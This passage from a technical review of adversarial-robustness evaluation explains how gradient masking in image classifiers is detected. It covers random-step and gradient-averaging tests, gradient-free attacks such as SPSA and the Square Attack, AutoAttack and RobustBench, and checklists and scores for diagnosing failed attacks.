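$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\eta), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

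The first step is random-sign noise because $\eta$ is Gaussian. On a linear loss with $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$, this step uses half the budget without raising the loss on average, so the expected gain falls from 44 standard deviations to 22. If the random step makes the attack much stronger instead, the gradient at the original image must be a worse guide for the attack than the gradient nearby.

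This test used ImageNet with $\varepsilon = 16/256$ and $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$. The attack was Step-LL, which takes a single step towards the least likely class. This table gives error rates, so a higher number means a stronger attack.

| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4, undefended | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3, undefended | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
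| Inception v3, trained on Step-LL | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, undefended | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, trained on Step-LL | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step raised the error on every network, including the undefended ones, so a modest increase isn't a sign that a defence masks its gradients. On the Step-LL-trained Inception v3, however, the error rose by 38 points, compared with about 10 on the undefended version.

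The two-step attack uses a gradient for both steps, so it should beat an attack whose first step is random. It did on four of the five networks, but on the Inception v3 trained with Step-LL, the random first step worked better. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples.

The random step also made direct attacks stronger than transferred ones, as expected. Without it, Step-LL examples computed on the trained v3 had fooled that model less often than those transferred from Inception v4. With it, the model's error rate was 64.8% on examples computed on the model itself, compared with 34.0% on the best transferred ones.

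The test can miss masking, though. The trained Inception-ResNet v2 also masks its gradients from single-step attacks, yet two gradient steps beat the random-step attack. The random step also revealed nothing on the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which PGD defeated completely. A random step helps if the misleading gradients occur only in a small area around the image. It probably failed on CIFAR-10 because the attack still took one large gradient step, which could overshoot the region of high loss just as FGSM does.

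On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that the test's result depended heavily on input dropout, which hides random pixels during training. They trained one architecture on FGSM examples with and without it. The random step raised the error from 4.3% to 40.6% without dropout, whereas the error fell slightly, from 11.6% to 11.1%, when dropout was used. Dropout had reduced the masking but probably not removed it, because FGSM reached only 8% of the available loss on the dropout-trained network, compared with 25% on the undefended one.

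A network can also learn to resist the random-step attack. When Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on this attack, its accuracy exceeded 90% under the same attack but fell to 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

### Averaging gradients over noisy copies

One random step gives the gradient at one nearby point, which may also be misleading. The attacker can instead compute gradients at many noisy copies of the image and average them. This estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average loss over the noise $\eta$:

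$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta_j, y)$$

Athalye and colleagues use the same identity against defences that randomly transform their inputs, so the randomness comes from the defence and not, as here, from the attacker.

Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an input works when the loss has a broad slope covered in small bumps. For example, the loss $x + 0.02\sin(100x)$ for a single input $x$ increases with $x$ overall, but its derivative, $1 + 2\cos(100x)$, is negative at a third of all points. An attacker who starts at one of those points moves the wrong way. Averaged over uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, the derivative lies between 0.89 and 1.11 wherever the attacker starts. With 50 noisy copies, the estimate has a standard error of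 about 0.2, so it almost always has the right sign.

The attacker can use this average in every step of PGD, which takes 50 times as much computation. The noise must be wide enough to cover several bumps, but noise that is too wide also flattens the slope the attacker wants to follow. The noisy copies can lie outside the budget, because only the final image has to respect it.

If a classifier rounds its inputs, every noisy copy has a gradient of zero, and so does the average. The identity fails here because the loss has jumps that the gradients don't capture. The attacker can still learn something from the labels. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that averaging a large number of misclassified noisy images produced a misclassified image only 0.33 from the original. A single sample of that noise typically has a length of about 2.8, even on an image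 as small as those in CIFAR-10. Averaging cancels most of the random part of each sample and keeps the part that points towards the boundary. This requires noise that causes many errors, which noise within a small budget rarely does.

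## What do gradient-free attacks and standard attack suites add?

A gradient-free attack measures how each change to the input affects the classifier's output and uses the results to choose the next change. It never backpropagates, so a zero gradient doesn't stop it directly, but it needs many more queries than PGD.

### Estimating a gradient with SPSA

Uesato and colleagues turned simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an old optimisation method, into an attack. The attack perturbs the input to lower the margin $J$, which is the true class's logit minus the highest rival logit. $J$ is negative when the classifier is wrong.

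At each step, the attacker draws $n$ random vectors $v_i$ whose entries are all 1 or −1. For each one, the attacker evaluates $J$ at two opposite displacements of size $\delta$ from the current image, and then averages the results:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{J(x+\delta v_i) - J(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i$$

The attacker moves the image against $\hat g$, projects it back into the budget and repeats. Suppose an image has two pixels and $J$ is linear with gradient $(3, -1)$. The draw $(1, 1)$ gives a slope of 2 and an estimate of $(2, 2)$, while the draw $(1, -1)$ gives a slope of 4 and an estimate of $(4, -4)$. The average of the two estimates is $(3, -1)$, the true gradient.

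With more pixels, each draw mixes one pixel's effect with those of all the others. If all 3072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, the error in one entry of a single estimate is typically 55 times that size. Averaging 8,192 draws reduces the error to about 0.6 times the entry's size, which gives the right sign about 95% of the time. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used a batch of 8,192 in each of 40 steps. That takes at least 327,680 queries for an image that the attack never breaks, whereas PGD would need 40 gradients for the same number of steps.

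SPSA can succeed where PGD fails because it measures the loss across a finite distance. The earlier one-pixel classifier rounds its input to the nearest hundredth. With $\delta = 0.01$, its scores at 0.53 and 0.51 differ by 0.02, so SPSA finds the correct slope of 1. With $\delta = 0.001$, both inputs round to 0.52 and SPSA finds a slope of zero. SPSA would also fail on the classifier that rounds the average of 3,072 values, just as random-sign noise does.

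Uesato and colleagues used SPSA against two defences that alter the image before classifying it. One applies JPEG compression, which has no useful derivative. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, its accuracy was 15% under transferred examples and 0% under SPSA. The other, PixelDefend, adjusts the image to make it more probable under a generative model, a calculation so long that gradients vanish when backpropagated through it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy fell from 75% under transferred FGSM to 10% under SPSA.

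Breaking some of the defences didn't require SPSA. The ImageNet denoiser is differentiable, so PGD on the whole pipeline was enough. For a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image, following the gradient of the expected loss reduced accuracy from 36% to about 1%. If an attacker can get a usable gradient, using it takes much less computation than estimating one.

### The Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a random search that uses the classifier's scores and doesn't estimate a gradient. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of a stripe by $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. It then picks a square at random, chooses a new sign for each colour channel inside it, and keeps the change only if the margin falls.

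The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a 224-by-224 image, they start about 50 pixels across (5% of the area) and end at about 3. Every change uses the full budget, except where that would push a pixel outside the valid range.

On 1,000 ImageNet images with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on every image the network had classified correctly. It needed 73 queries on average, with a median of 11. For VGG-16 the median was 1, so the stripes alone usually worked. The average for ResNet-50 rose to 401 queries when Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of altered pixels over the image and chose every sign independently. They explain that convolutional filters respond to patches of neighbouring pixels, and a square covers more complete patches than other shapes of the same area.

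The gradient-free attack was also tested on two MNIST networks that mask their gradients: the $\ell_\infty$-trained network with threshold filters and the one trained with logit squeezing. SignHunter and Bandits are other gradient-free attacks.

| Attack | $\ell_\infty$-trained, $\ell_2$ budget 2.5 | Logit squeezing, $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| PGD, many starts | 36.0% (100 starts) | 5.0% (10,000 starts) |
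| Bandits | 32.4% | 37.3% |
| SignHunter | 94.9% | 65.7% |
| Square Attack | 2.4% | 2.6% |

A single run of the Square Attack lowered accuracy more than 10,000 runs of PGD. But an evaluator who used SignHunter for the $\ell_2$ test would have seen 94.9% accuracy and might have concluded that PGD was working well. SignHunter searches only the corners of a small $\ell_\infty$ box that fits inside the $\ell_2$ budget, so it can't concentrate the change on a few pixels.

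### Attacks that see only the label

Some attacks don't need scores. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) starts from a misclassified image, which it makes by mixing noise into the original until the label changes. A binary search along the line between the two images then finds the decision boundary. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

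At the boundary, small random displacements change the label about half the time. The attack adds up the displacements that give a wrong label and subtracts those that give the right one. The total points roughly towards the misclassified side. The attack steps in that direction, halving the step until the image is misclassified, then searches back towards the original again. The first direction estimate takes 100 queries, and later ones take more.

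Chen and colleagues report that after 1,000 queries per image on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, about 70% of their attack's adversarial examples were within 8/255 of the original. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well. For the $\ell_2$ version of their attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the median distance was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. ImageNet is harder, with medians of 9.75, 2.30 and 0.84 at the same query counts.

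Extreme confidence doesn't obstruct this attack, because multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every label unchanged. But each query returns very little information, so an evaluator with access to the scores will usually do better to use them.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines three gradient attacks with the Square Attack and fixes all their settings in advance. This stops a defender from choosing, perhaps by accident, a step size that makes the defence look good.

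Two of the attacks use APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, which can take a pixel across its whole allowed range, and each move carries over part of the previous one. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far.

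One APGD run uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, whose untargeted form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has a logit of 7 and the others have 4 and 1, the value is $-3/6 = -0.5$. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.5, while the Carlini-Wagner loss goes from −3 to −300. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss that aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Against the feature-scattering model, targeting lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 37.3%.

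The third gradient attack, FAB, minimises the size of the perturbation, like the original Carlini-Wagner attack. It treats the decision boundary as flat near the current image, moves towards the nearest point on it, and repeats. The Square Attack can make up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models. These five CIFAR-10 results include those for models by Atzmon et al., Pang et al. and Xiao et al. The perturbation budget is 8/255 or the almost identical 0.031.

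| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted ratio | FAB | Square | Per-image worst case | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Feature scattering | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% | 60.6% |
| Atzmon | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

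AutoAttack reduces each row to its per-image worst case. For Xiao's model, the average of the four cells is 43.0%, the lowest cell is 20.4%, and the per-image worst case is 18.5%. The per-image worst case is usually close to the lowest cell. Among the 46 models in the paper's main results, the gap was never more than 2.2 points, much smaller than in the ten-image example at the start.

Running several attacks is more useful as a guard against one failing completely. APGD with cross-entropy left Pang's model at 89.5% accuracy, although two other attacks reduced it to zero. FAB left Xiao's model at its clean accuracy of 79.3%. The targeted ratio loss was the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on the same model.

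AutoAttack was not tuned to any of these defences, yet it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 models. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 for 8. In the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a PGD attack with 180 restarts.

### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack to rank models on the RobustBench leaderboard, but they exclude classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers with random components, and classifiers that, like PixelDefend, run an optimisation loop on each input. These designs often make the standard attacks fail without adding much robustness.

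The rules don't detect every problem. With the gradient attacks alone, Xiao's model would have looked more than 10 points more robust than it did after the Square Attack. When Croce and colleagues ran the Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell further, from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished.

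The leaderboard also shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found, if it is below AutoAttack's. RobustBench's package page invites people to submit stronger attacks, including ones designed for a single defence. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) draws on AutoAttack's four attacks but uses an automatic search to decide how to combine them.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) reports that the best scores on CIFAR-10 in 2024 were 71.1% with extra training data and 66.6% without. The best score on ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, was 59.6%. The leaderboard still accepts new entries, so later models may have scored higher.

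### Randomised ensembles

Boytsov and colleagues then built a classifier that appeared to beat the CIFAR-10 record by almost 20 points. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only the denoiser on adversarial examples, using a tiny learning rate and at most one pass through the data. Every part of the denoiser is differentiable, and it learned to return its input almost unchanged, yet it made gradients nearly useless.

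They also made three-network ensembles that answer each query with one network chosen at random. The results are for ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations of up to 8/255. In the last column, the attacker computes gradients as if the denoiser weren't there.

| Classifier | Clean | PGD | Square | PGD ignoring the denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| One network with a denoiser | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
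| Three networks chosen at random | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Three with denoisers, chosen at random | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The denoiser defeats PGD and random choice defeats the Square Attack, but a model needs both defences to withstand both attacks. The last ensemble kept 70% accuracy against AutoAttack's gradient attacks for randomised models followed by the Square Attack. A similar ensemble of vision transformers kept 74%, but its accuracy fell to 1% when the attacker ignored the denoiser.

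The apparent record came from networks that Boytsov and colleagues had first trained adversarially at 2/255. With denoisers and random choice, these networks had 90.8% accuracy under the same combination of attacks. Adversarial examples made on the networks without their denoisers reduced that accuracy to 18.2%, so the networks had some robustness, but at least 72 points of the original figure were false.

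The Square Attack probably fails because of its rule for accepting changes. It keeps a change if the new margin is lower than the lowest recorded so far. Suppose the three networks have margins of 2, 3 and 7 on the current image, the lowest recorded margin is 2, and a new square would lower all three by 0.5. The attack keeps the square only if the first network is the one queried, because the others would return 2.5 and 6.5, so it rejects a useful change two times out of three. It can also accept a square that works against the first network but makes the other two harder to fool.

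Averaging several answers helps, but it takes many queries. Single answers in this example have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so reliably detecting a drop of 0.5 would take roughly 150 queries for each average. A budget of 5,000 queries would then cover about 33 proposed squares. Croce and Hein averaged 20 answers when they ran the Square Attack on randomised defences, which left them time for only 1,000 iterations. One randomised ensemble kept 78.6% accuracy under this attack and 48.8% under APGD with cross-entropy.

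SPSA has a similar problem, since the two queries in a pair may go to different networks. With $\delta = 0.01$ and margins of 2 and 7, the estimated slope would be 250 even if each network's margin were the same at both points. PGD doesn't compare outputs from separate queries. Each gradient it receives is correct for the network that produced it, and adversarial examples tend to transfer between networks with the same architecture.

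Random choice doesn't always defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also tested ensembles of three different architectures without denoisers, and AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the average accuracy of their members under PGD. RobustBench's ban on randomised models keeps the denoiser ensembles off the leaderboard, but someone running AutoAttack themselves could easily miss its warning about randomness. Even if they followed the warning, they would switch to a version that contains only gradient attacks, which the denoisers defeat.

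### Comparing gradient-free and gradient attacks

If a gradient-free attack lowers accuracy clearly more than a gradient attack with the same norm and budget, the gradient attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist. A small difference may only reflect how much computation each attack used. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, the Square Attack left 88.6% accuracy and AutoAttack's best gradient attack left 90.6%. But the strongest white-box attack then published against that network left 88.13%, slightly lower than the 88.25% that Andriushchenko and colleagues reached with 50 restarts of the Square Attack.

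Similar results from gradient-based and gradient-free attacks are mildly reassuring, especially if the attacks agree image by image. Uesato and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* reports 61.1% under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA for its strongest model, with similar final losses on most images. But both attacks minimised the same margin, so their agreement doesn't rule out a misleading loss like the one in the adversarial interpolation network.

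A gradient-free attack normally does less damage than PGD if the gradients are useful. Boytsov and colleagues tested three adversarially trained ResNets, which kept 42% to 53% accuracy under PGD and 53% to 65% under an attack that estimated gradients from queries. However, a weak result is informative only if the gradient-free attack can work on that kind of classifier, which the evaluator can check by running it on the same system without the defence. The Square Attack left 76% accuracy on the randomised ensemble without denoisers, although PGD had reduced it to 2%. The 74% accuracy that the Square Attack left on the ensemble with denoisers therefore can't be used to judge robustness.

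## How far can checklists and numerical scores diagnose masking?

Several comparisons in the earlier sections match Athalye and colleagues' 2018 list of five warning signs, each a result that a working gradient attack shouldn't produce.

| Warning sign | Why a working attack doesn't produce it |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one | An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it |
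| A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one | A white-box attacker can also run every black-box attack |
| Accuracy stays above 0% with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses | A useful gradient finds errors far more efficiently than chance |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | It still allows every smaller change, and many more besides |

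Any one of these signs shows that the attack is missing adversarial examples, whether because of masking, a bug or poor settings. Passing all five checks is much weaker evidence that the defence isn't masking gradients, because all the attacks may be failing. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case.

Athalye and colleagues found one of the signs of masking in the published results for thermometer encoding. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the code changes in jumps, the defence's designers built a special white-box attack for it and trained the network against that attack. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031, the network kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% under examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network.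 The white-box attack was therefore missing adversarial examples on at least 13% of the images. Athalye and colleagues showed that it was missing many more by computing gradients through a smooth approximation of the encoding, which reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that PGD training achieves without the encoding.

### Running the checks on five networks

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* gives enough CIFAR-10 results to run every check except random sampling. In this table, "clipped" means ordinary training with a limit on the size of the weight gradients. The budget is 8/255 unless the heading gives another.

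| Training | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, unlimited | SPSA (gradient-free) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| FGSM at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Clipped | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

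The PGD-trained network passes. The FGSM-trained network also passes if PGD is the white-box attack, which is reasonable because PGD reduces its accuracy to zero. If FGSM were the only white-box attack, the network's 1.0% accuracy under SPSA would reveal the masking.

Adversarial interpolation fails the unlimited-attack check, because PGD with no limit still leaves 4.0% accuracy. Doubling the budget also lowers accuracy by only 3.5 points. However, Ma and colleagues found that an unlimited attack reduced accuracy to zero on the adversarial interpolation network they tested, so the unlimited-attack check can give different results for the same kind of training.

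The clipped network passes every check, yet AutoAttack reduces its accuracy from 11.5% to zero. The checks do worse on feature scattering, where PGD leaves far higher accuracy than AutoAttack. SPSA lowers accuracy by only half a point more than PGD, too little to mean anything on a test set of this size, and the other checks look normal.

### What the 2019 guidelines add

Carlini and colleagues included these comparisons in a longer checklist and added ways to examine an attack while it runs, such as plotting the loss at each iteration for a single image. If the loss jumps up and down, the step size is probably too large. If it is still improving at the last step, the attack needs more steps, and if it never moves, the gradient is probably zero. The plot is harder to interpret if the loss improves smoothly and then levels off while the model still classifies the image correctly, because the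 attack may have reached the true maximum or only a local one.

A second plot shows the attack's success rate against the number of iterations, and the curve should level off. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the iterations and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. They write that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of 1/255, but they cite a case that needed a million steps.

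"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" calls the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget one of the most useful diagnostics. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows and eventually reach 0%. The original Carlini-Wagner attack gives the whole curve in one run, because it returns the size of the smallest perturbation it finds for each image. PGD needs a separate run for each budget, or a binary search for the smallest budget that works on each image.

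Other checks can help locate the part of a defence that obstructs the attack. The evaluator can remove the components meant to provide robustness and attack what remains. If the attack still fails, something else in the model is obstructing it. With a randomised defence, the evaluator can fix the random choices, attack that version, and then gradually restore the randomness. When a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the evaluator can check whether the images involved have anything in common.

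Carlini and colleagues say the items on their list are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some useless defences to pass every item, and they note that the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences at the time, doesn't satisfy them all.

### A defence that passed

By 2022, many papers on randomised defences were using the five signs as a pass-or-fail test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, a defence called parametric noise injection. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers each time the network classifies an image. Training sets the strength of the noise along with the weights.

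They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, using adversarial training in every case. PGD had 10 steps and 5 restarts. In the last column, the attacker averaged 25 gradients at each step, computing each with different noise. These are some of the results at a budget of 4/255:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.1% | 61.7% | 50.9% | – |
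| Noise in the weights | 82.0% | 71.2% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Noise in the layer outputs | 82.1% | 67.3% | 55.1% | 42.6% |

Under ordinary PGD, a network with noise in its weights seemed 9.7 points more robust than the one without noise, but it was 6.4 points less robust when the attack used averaged gradients. Popovic and colleagues tested ten noisy ResNets and six noisy transformers. All of them were more accurate than their baselines under ordinary PGD and less accurate under PGD with averaged gradients, though the transformers fell only 1 to 2 points below their baselines.

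The evidence for the counterexample is incomplete, because the claim that noise injection passes all five checks comes from the paper that introduced the defence, and Popovic and colleagues don't report repeating the checks on their own ImageNet networks. But noise could plausibly pass. It weakens both FGSM and PGD, so PGD still does more damage than FGSM, as the table shows. It also obstructs many gradient-free attacks, so the black-box comparison looks normal too. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but caution that this may still miss some cases.

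### Passing as evidence

A defence can also show a clear anomaly that none of the five signs covers. In *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) added a second network that takes the image and produces a matrix for correcting the first network's predictions. They ran the tests from Athalye and colleagues to argue that the defence doesn't mask gradients. Their main CIFAR-10 results use budgets of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. The DDN attack, like the Carlini-Wagner attack, looks for a small $\ell_2$ change.

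| Training | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner, $\ell_2$ | DDN, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.4% | 42.4% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| With the correction network | 82.7% | 44.8% | 39.4% | 43.2% | 10.6% |

The two $\ell_2$ attacks, DDN and Carlini-Wagner, are equally strong against ordinary PGD training. With the correction network, DDN succeeds where Carlini-Wagner fails on at least 32.5% of the test images. The five signs can't reveal this difference, because both are iterative white-box attacks and none of the signs compares two attacks of that kind.

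The 0.0% in the first row is also suspicious. Fooling Vivek and Babu's PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network took an average $\ell_2$ change of 0.88, so an attack limited to 0.5 must have failed on some of its images. The networks differ, but the attacks in this table may have exceeded their stated limit. If the Carlini-Wagner attack had no effective limit, the 43.2% accuracy it left would be one of the warning signs. Under AutoAttack, the correction network adds only 0.4 points, which could be chance.

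Papers still offer agreement between attacks as evidence of robustness. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, defend a malware detector by rounding a program's features, more coarsely when the detector is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they run the detector ten times with random parts switched off. They report these success rates, where lower is better for the defender:

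| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| FGSM, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 31.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 35.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 37.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 18.7% |
| Adaptive attack | 31.5% |

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi conclude that the consistent results indicate "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking", but the evidence is thin. FGSM had three times PGD's budget, so comparing the two isn't a valid check. Random choices can make gradient-free attacks fail, as they did for Boytsov and colleagues' ensembles, so the low success rates of the Square Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack aren't very reassuring. The biggest concern is the adaptive attack, which used at most 50 queries per sample. It succeeded less often than plain PGD, even though it approximates the gradient of the rounding and averages over the randomness, and plain PGD does neither. Unless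 its budget was smaller than PGD's, it was probably not working well.

### Scores for the degree of masking

A checklist gives only a yes or a no for each item. *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, a single-author preprint with drafting notes still in its text, tries to measure how much a network masks its gradients. It tests five metrics on 25 networks:

- The gradient norm is the average length of the loss gradient at the image.
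- FGSM-PGD cosine similarity compares the directions of the changes that the two attacks make.
- PGD collinearity is the average cosine similarity between the perturbations at consecutive steps of PGD.
- Linearisation error measures how far a straight-line prediction from the image misses the predicted class's logit at a perturbed image, as a fraction of the true logit.
- Robustness information compares the direction in which the logits change at the image with the same direction at a nearby point on the decision boundary.

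If $p^{(i)}$ is the perturbation at step $i$ of a $K$-step attack, PGD collinearity is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\cos\big(p^{(i)},\ p^{(i+1)}\big)\right]$$

It is close to 1 when the attack keeps its course and falls when later steps have to correct earlier ones.

The preprint recommends cosine similarity and collinearity because they correlate best with two accuracy gaps, FGSM minus PGD and FGSM minus AutoAttack. The last two columns of this table show how many points FGSM and PGD overstate accuracy by, compared with AutoAttack.

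| Training | Cosine similarity | Collinearity | FGSM's overstatement | PGD's overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only (ResNet-18) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 43.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| FGSM at 16/255 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| Clipped | 0.12 | 0.06 | 54.0 | 11.5 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 0.45 | 0.30 | 37.0 | 34.5 |
| Feature scattering | 0.48 | 0.31 | 32.5 | 28.5 |

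An undefended network gets the lowest scores in the table, although it has no defence to mask its gradients and PGD fools it on every image. So a low score shows that the loss surface is sharply curved near the image, which also happens with ordinary training.

The scores also track FGSM's failures much more closely than PGD's. PGD is most misleading on the adversarial interpolation and feature-scattering networks, yet both score far higher than the clipped network. This makes sense because the cosine similarity uses PGD's direction as the reference, so the score is high even if PGD and FGSM go the same wrong way.

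The scores are more useful for comparing defences with one another. The other nine published defences in the preprint have cosine similarities between 0.65 and 0.77, so scores of 0.45 and 0.48 stand out. According to the preprint, scores depend on the architecture, so the evaluator first needs a trusted robust network with the same architecture to compare against.

Robustness information performs worst. It gives nearly the same score to a network trained on FGSM examples (0.79) and one trained on PGD examples (0.81), both at 16/255, although their accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 0% and 33% respectively.

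### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, examine the attack instead of scoring the network. They define six indicators, each with a remedy:

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the derivative of the faulty component |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by at least 10% on average very close to the image | Average over the defence's randomness or over noisy copies |
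| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that isn't one | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving near the end | Use more steps or change the step size |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a substitute model but not the real defence | Adapt the loss to the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

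For incomplete optimisation, they record the best loss $\hat L^{(i)}$ found up to step $i$ and calculate how much of the total improvement came in the last $k$ of $n$ steps:

$$D = \frac{\big|\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-k)}\big|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}}$$

The attacks minimise the loss. If the loss falls from 10 to 2 over the whole run and was 3 ten steps before the end, the last ten steps account for 1/8 of the decrease, so $D = 12.5\%$. This is above the indicator's 1% threshold, so the attack needs more steps.

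Before the main attack, the evaluator tests a few images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, since either problem would make a full run pointless. After the attack, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack fails and none of these checks finds a problem, the evaluator reruns it with an unlimited perturbation budget.

Pintor and colleagues found silent success, an implementation error, in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks. On a defence by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, the original attack had found and then discarded adversarial examples for 23% of the images. That evaluation also triggered the indicators for unstable predictions, incomplete optimisation and unconstrained failure. Pintor and colleagues corrected the code,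 added steps and averaged over 2,000 noisy copies of each image, which lowered accuracy from 67% to 9%. The revised attack still triggered two indicators on some images, so a better attack might lower accuracy further.

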